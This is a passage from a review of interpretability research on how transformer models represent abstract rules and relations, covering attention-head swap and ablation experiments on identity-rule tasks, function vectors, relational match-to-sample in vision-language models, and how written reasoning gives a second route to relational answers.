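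If a head carries the word "ks", copying its output from the source prompt to the base prompt changes nothing. If it carries the variable, the copy changes A to B, and the model should shift towards "ixe". Neither prompt produces "ixe" on its own, so carrying over the source's answer wouldn't cause this shift.

Swaps at the third word of each example had this effect in early layers, and swaps at the end of the prompt had it in middle layers. Only a small share of the heads contributed. The score measures how far the model's preference shifts from one answer toward the other, so a head can score high without changing the model's answer by itself.

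The swap test for retrieval heads is weaker. Both prompts follow the same rule, but the two words of the unfinished example trade places, so the predicted answer is just the source prompt's answer. A head that only passed on a word retrieved by another component would also pass the test. The attention patterns provide evidence that these heads retrieve the word themselves. At the end of an ABA prompt, they attend mainly to the first word of the unfinished example, and at the end of an ABB prompt they attend to the second.

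The team also removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three groups. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result.

The swap tests covered 13 models from four families. With ten examples, every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model was nearly perfect and had all three kinds of head, in the expected order. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had hardly any abstraction heads. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has 2 billion. These results suggest that the heads contribute to success, but the families also differ in training data and design.

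Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in analogies between strings of letters and in verbal analogies. However, the heads that mattered for verbal analogies often differed from those that mattered for the other tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. Verbal analogies may also allow a different solution. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on two groups of items with matching relations. It learned to get from an item to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector each time, without variables or pointers, and they report similar signs in pretrained language models. Such a learned vector would not work for "ks" and "ixe", which have no established counterparts.

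### How abstract the variables are

In both rules, A is always the first place and B the second, so "variable A" and "first column" mean the same thing. Position also seems to determine where the symbolic induction heads read. In a test with four-word patterns, their queries and keys correlated more strongly with a word's place in its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29). The procedure could be described more plainly as finding which column the third column repeated in earlier rows, then copying from that column again.

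This is still a symbolic procedure in a modest sense, because the column label does not depend on the words, leads to a different word in each row and helps determine the answer. But the ABA task does not show that the model can combine such labels into larger expressions, an ability Fodor and Pylyshyn would have wanted.

Yang and colleagues compared the abstraction heads' outputs across prompts and found that the labels also carry traces of the particular words. A decoder trained to read the rule from these outputs on one set of words was over 98% accurate on new words, so part of the output represents the rule independently of the words. This doesn't show that later heads use that part. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues said that the model more likely implements an approximate version of their procedure. They leave this question open in the later version.

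*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) provides better causal evidence on this point. Wessel repeated the analysis on three smaller models and found the three stages in each. She then inserted head outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with no examples, which contained only the two words of an unfinished item. The table shows how often the models then followed the ABA rule.

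| Model | No swap | Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt sharing the two words | Symbolic induction heads, from a prompt with different words | Symbolic induction and retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1% | 31% | 23% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 72% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0% | 6.5% | 1% | 44% |

In Llama, the inserted outputs worked equally well when the two prompts shared no words, so they carried the rule. In Gemma, the effect was somewhat smaller when the words differed. Qwen's scores for ABA are too low to compare, but for ABB the heads had about half the effect when the words differed. The last column is harder to interpret because the inserted retrieval-head outputs come from a prompt that ends in the same two words and may carry the answer itself.

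Wessel concludes that the examples in a prompt strengthen a signal in an existing mechanism rather than create the procedure. In Gemma, the same heads ranked highest with one example as with ten, while their effects grew up to eightfold. She also added one averaged vector for each rule to prompts without examples, which raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when the retrieval heads were switched off. This is good evidence that the retrieval heads act after the rule has been supplied, although she had to multiply the vector by 25, which may have produced internal states that no ordinary prompt does.

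She uses the same method as Yang and colleagues, so she would miss the same things, including any head that serves both rules equally. She also notes that the task is "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation".

A more serious doubt comes from work on function vectors. These are summed head outputs that make a model perform a task when added to its activations on another prompt. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are essentially their symbolic induction heads, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) showed that function vectors depend on a prompt's format. The vectors for "antonym" from open questions and multiple-choice questions were nearly unrelated.

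In one test, the model had to respond to "salty". A function vector from English open questions made "sweet" more likely, while one from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket. Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose output stayed much the same across formats and made "sweet" more likely every time, but these heads had smaller effects on the answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, none of the 20 heads with the largest causal effects were among the 20 that best represented a concept across formats.

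None of the seven relations tested was ABA or ABB, so the results don't contradict the three-stage procedure. But they do show that a test for abstraction has to vary the layout of the prompt as well as the words. Every prompt in the identity-rule experiments had the same layout, and nobody knows whether a Llama model would represent "A" in the same way if the three words were scattered through a sentence.

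### A relational stage in vision transformers

Before this work on language models, *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) found that vision transformers process objects in two stages. A perceptual stage first forms a representation of each object. In the relational stage, patches of one object attend mostly to patches of the other, and the network determines whether the objects match. This second stage does not depend on having memorised the individual objects.

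Lepori and colleagues found one direction for "same" and another for "different" in the internal state of a network performing relational match-to-sample. These directions stayed constant when the objects' appearance changed. Adding the "different" vector to the state for any matching pair flipped the network's intermediate judgement.

This is the closest parallel in a larger model to the stored truth values of the two-relations algorithm. However, adding a vector is a weaker test than an interchange intervention, because the resulting state may not be one that any image produces. Lepori and colleagues also describe the abstraction in this stage as limited.

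### Matching objects or relations

Minegishi and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text on a relational match-to-sample task. The model receives two sample images, each labelled with a nonsense word such as "XXX", and must choose which of two further images is also an XXX. For example, each sample might show a small, a large and a small shape in a row. One option repeats this size pattern with new objects, while the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

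The table gives the percentage of relational choices. Both options are sensible readings of "XXX", so this score measures a preference for relations over objects, not accuracy. The main set has 729 trials, each shown with the options in both orders. A score of 50% may mean that a model guesses or always chooses the image in the same position, while a score well below 50% means that it prefers familiar objects.

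| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |

For direct answers, the models were prompted to give only a final line, without reasoning. Outsiders can't check what a closed model such as GPT-5.4 computes before that line appears.

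The objects in the relational option all had the same shape, like those in each sample, whereas the object option mixed shapes. This gave the relational option an advantage unrelated to size or colour patterns. When Minegishi and colleagues removed this difference, the scores of the six models they retested changed by at most two percentage points. With a harder relation, in which the samples shared only the number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the relational option 82.5% of the time, so its perfect score on the main set partly reflects how simple that set is.

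### How far the comparison with children holds

Larger models in a family generally chose the relation more often, which Minegishi and colleagues compare with the relational shift in children. The Gemma-4 family fits this comparison well. Its smallest model chose the relation 26% of the time, and its largest did so 100% of the time.

InternVL3 fits less well. Its two smallest models scored about 50%, the 8-billion-parameter model mostly chose objects, and only the largest reliably chose relations. The smallest Qwen3.5 models also scored near 50%. The smallest models in both families therefore showed no preference between objects and relations, which could mean that they didn't follow the task.

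The comparison also likens separately trained models of different sizes to one child growing up, but to study development in a model, researchers would have to test it repeatedly during training. In Christie and Gentner's experiments, hearing a made-up name helped children match relations. Minegishi and colleagues presented a made-up name to every model, so their results can't show whether names also help models. The parallel fairly describes how the choices change with size, but it is weak evidence that children and models change for the same reasons.

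### Heads that favour one match or the other

In the open models, Minegishi and colleagues measured how similar the internal states for the four images were at each layer. In the early layers, the samples were closest to the option with the familiar objects. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, they became closer to the relational option at about 45% of the network's depth in the 4-billion-parameter model and 30% in the 9-billion-parameter one. This shift did not occur in the smallest Qwen3.5 model.

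They describe this as two circuits in competition. The scores slightly exaggerate the contrast because the two similarity patterns they looked for are correlated at −0.5. A layer that matched the object pattern perfectly would score −0.5 for the relational pattern even if the network had no competing circuits.

Head swaps are therefore more important evidence. In Gemma-4-26B, the researchers copied the outputs of attention heads between two versions of a trial, one where the relational option was image A and one where it was image B. Swapping most heads had little effect. One head in layer 28 of 30 strongly supported the relational choice, and one in layer 12 supported the object choice. In six other models, a few heads also accounted for most of the relational effect.

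The swap test cannot distinguish a head that compares size patterns from one that only passes on the finished choice of "A" or "B". The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the strongest relational head is just before the output.

A further test used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule for transforming coloured grids. Switching off the top three relational heads lowered accuracy more than switching off three random heads. Since the answers are grids, this suggests that the relational heads do more than choose between two letters. But the random heads came from anywhere in the network, and heads near the output may matter more than average for almost any task.

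Minegishi and colleagues say that by "circuit" they mean layers and heads with a measurable effect, not a complete account of how those parts work together. Their claims rest on a few influential heads. Yang and colleagues give more evidence. They assign each group of heads a role and support it with swaps, attention patterns and removals, but they haven't traced every connection from the input words to the answer. Lepori and colleagues' evidence for vision transformers is a division into stages and a pair of directions that control an intermediate judgement.

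*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more complete account of a simpler task. In three language models with three to four billion parameters, it traces the choice between two labels from the attention heads that detect repeated words to the layers that read out the answer. It also compares removing important heads with removing random heads from the same layers, which is a fairer control than the one in the ARC test. No study of a pretrained model has yet done this for relational match-to-sample.

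### Two routes to the same answer

The most surprising result came from switching off relational heads in Gemma-4-26B and then asking the model to reason in writing. Each figure is the percentage of 60 judgements in which the model made the relational choice.

| Heads switched off | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The strongest relational head | 86.7 | 100.0 |
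| The three strongest relational heads | 50.0 | 100.0 |

With the three heads turned off, the model's direct answers showed no preference for the relation. The preference returned completely when the model wrote out its reasoning, even though the heads were still off. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning produces the relational answer through a separate mechanism. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had already suggested that explicit reasoning might be a second mechanism for learning from a prompt.

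It is less clear how separate the two routes are. The 50% could again come from guessing or from always naming the same image. If the three heads mainly carry an unwritten choice to the final letter, the model may still have detected the pattern without them but been unable to turn it into a direct answer. When it writes out its reasoning, it could put the choice into the text and then copy it. The two routes would then share the comparison of patterns and differ in how the result reaches the answer. Alternatively, the model might compare the patterns differently when it writes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it didn't test the many relational heads with smaller effects, which remained on.

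Either way, the same model can give the same answer about the same four images through different internal steps, so the algorithm it uses can depend on the prompt. Causal abstraction can accommodate this, because a claim that a model implements an algorithm always concerns a stated set of inputs, and the instruction to reason step by step is part of the input. But findings from tests of direct answers may not apply when the model writes out its reasoning. Switching off the relational heads also wouldn't reliably stop a model from using relations.

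The routes can also lead to different mistakes. Without written reasoning, the Anthropic models that were not already perfect chose the relational option 63% of the time when only colours formed a pattern, and 99% when only sizes did. With written reasoning, both figures were 98.6%. Someone who knew only that the models could match relations would not have predicted the weakness with colours, or that written reasoning would remove it.

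Written reasoning also changes where a symbolic procedure could be. When a model answers directly, any relation it stores must be in its numerical states. When it writes "small, large, small" and later reads it back, the relation is in the text as discrete symbols, without the particular objects. In one example of written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 names the pattern shared by the samples before it considers the options.

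That is not enough to show that the model follows the steps it writes. It might choose an answer before the reasoning begins, then write a plausible justification. Gemma's perfect scores without the relational heads suggest that the writing contributes to its answers, but they don't show which words matter. An interchange intervention on the text would help test this. Researchers would stop the model after it has written "small, large, small", replace this with "small, small, large", and offer it one new image with each pattern. If the model switched to the image that fits the altered description, the written relation would serve the same function as a stored truth value in the two-relations algorithm.
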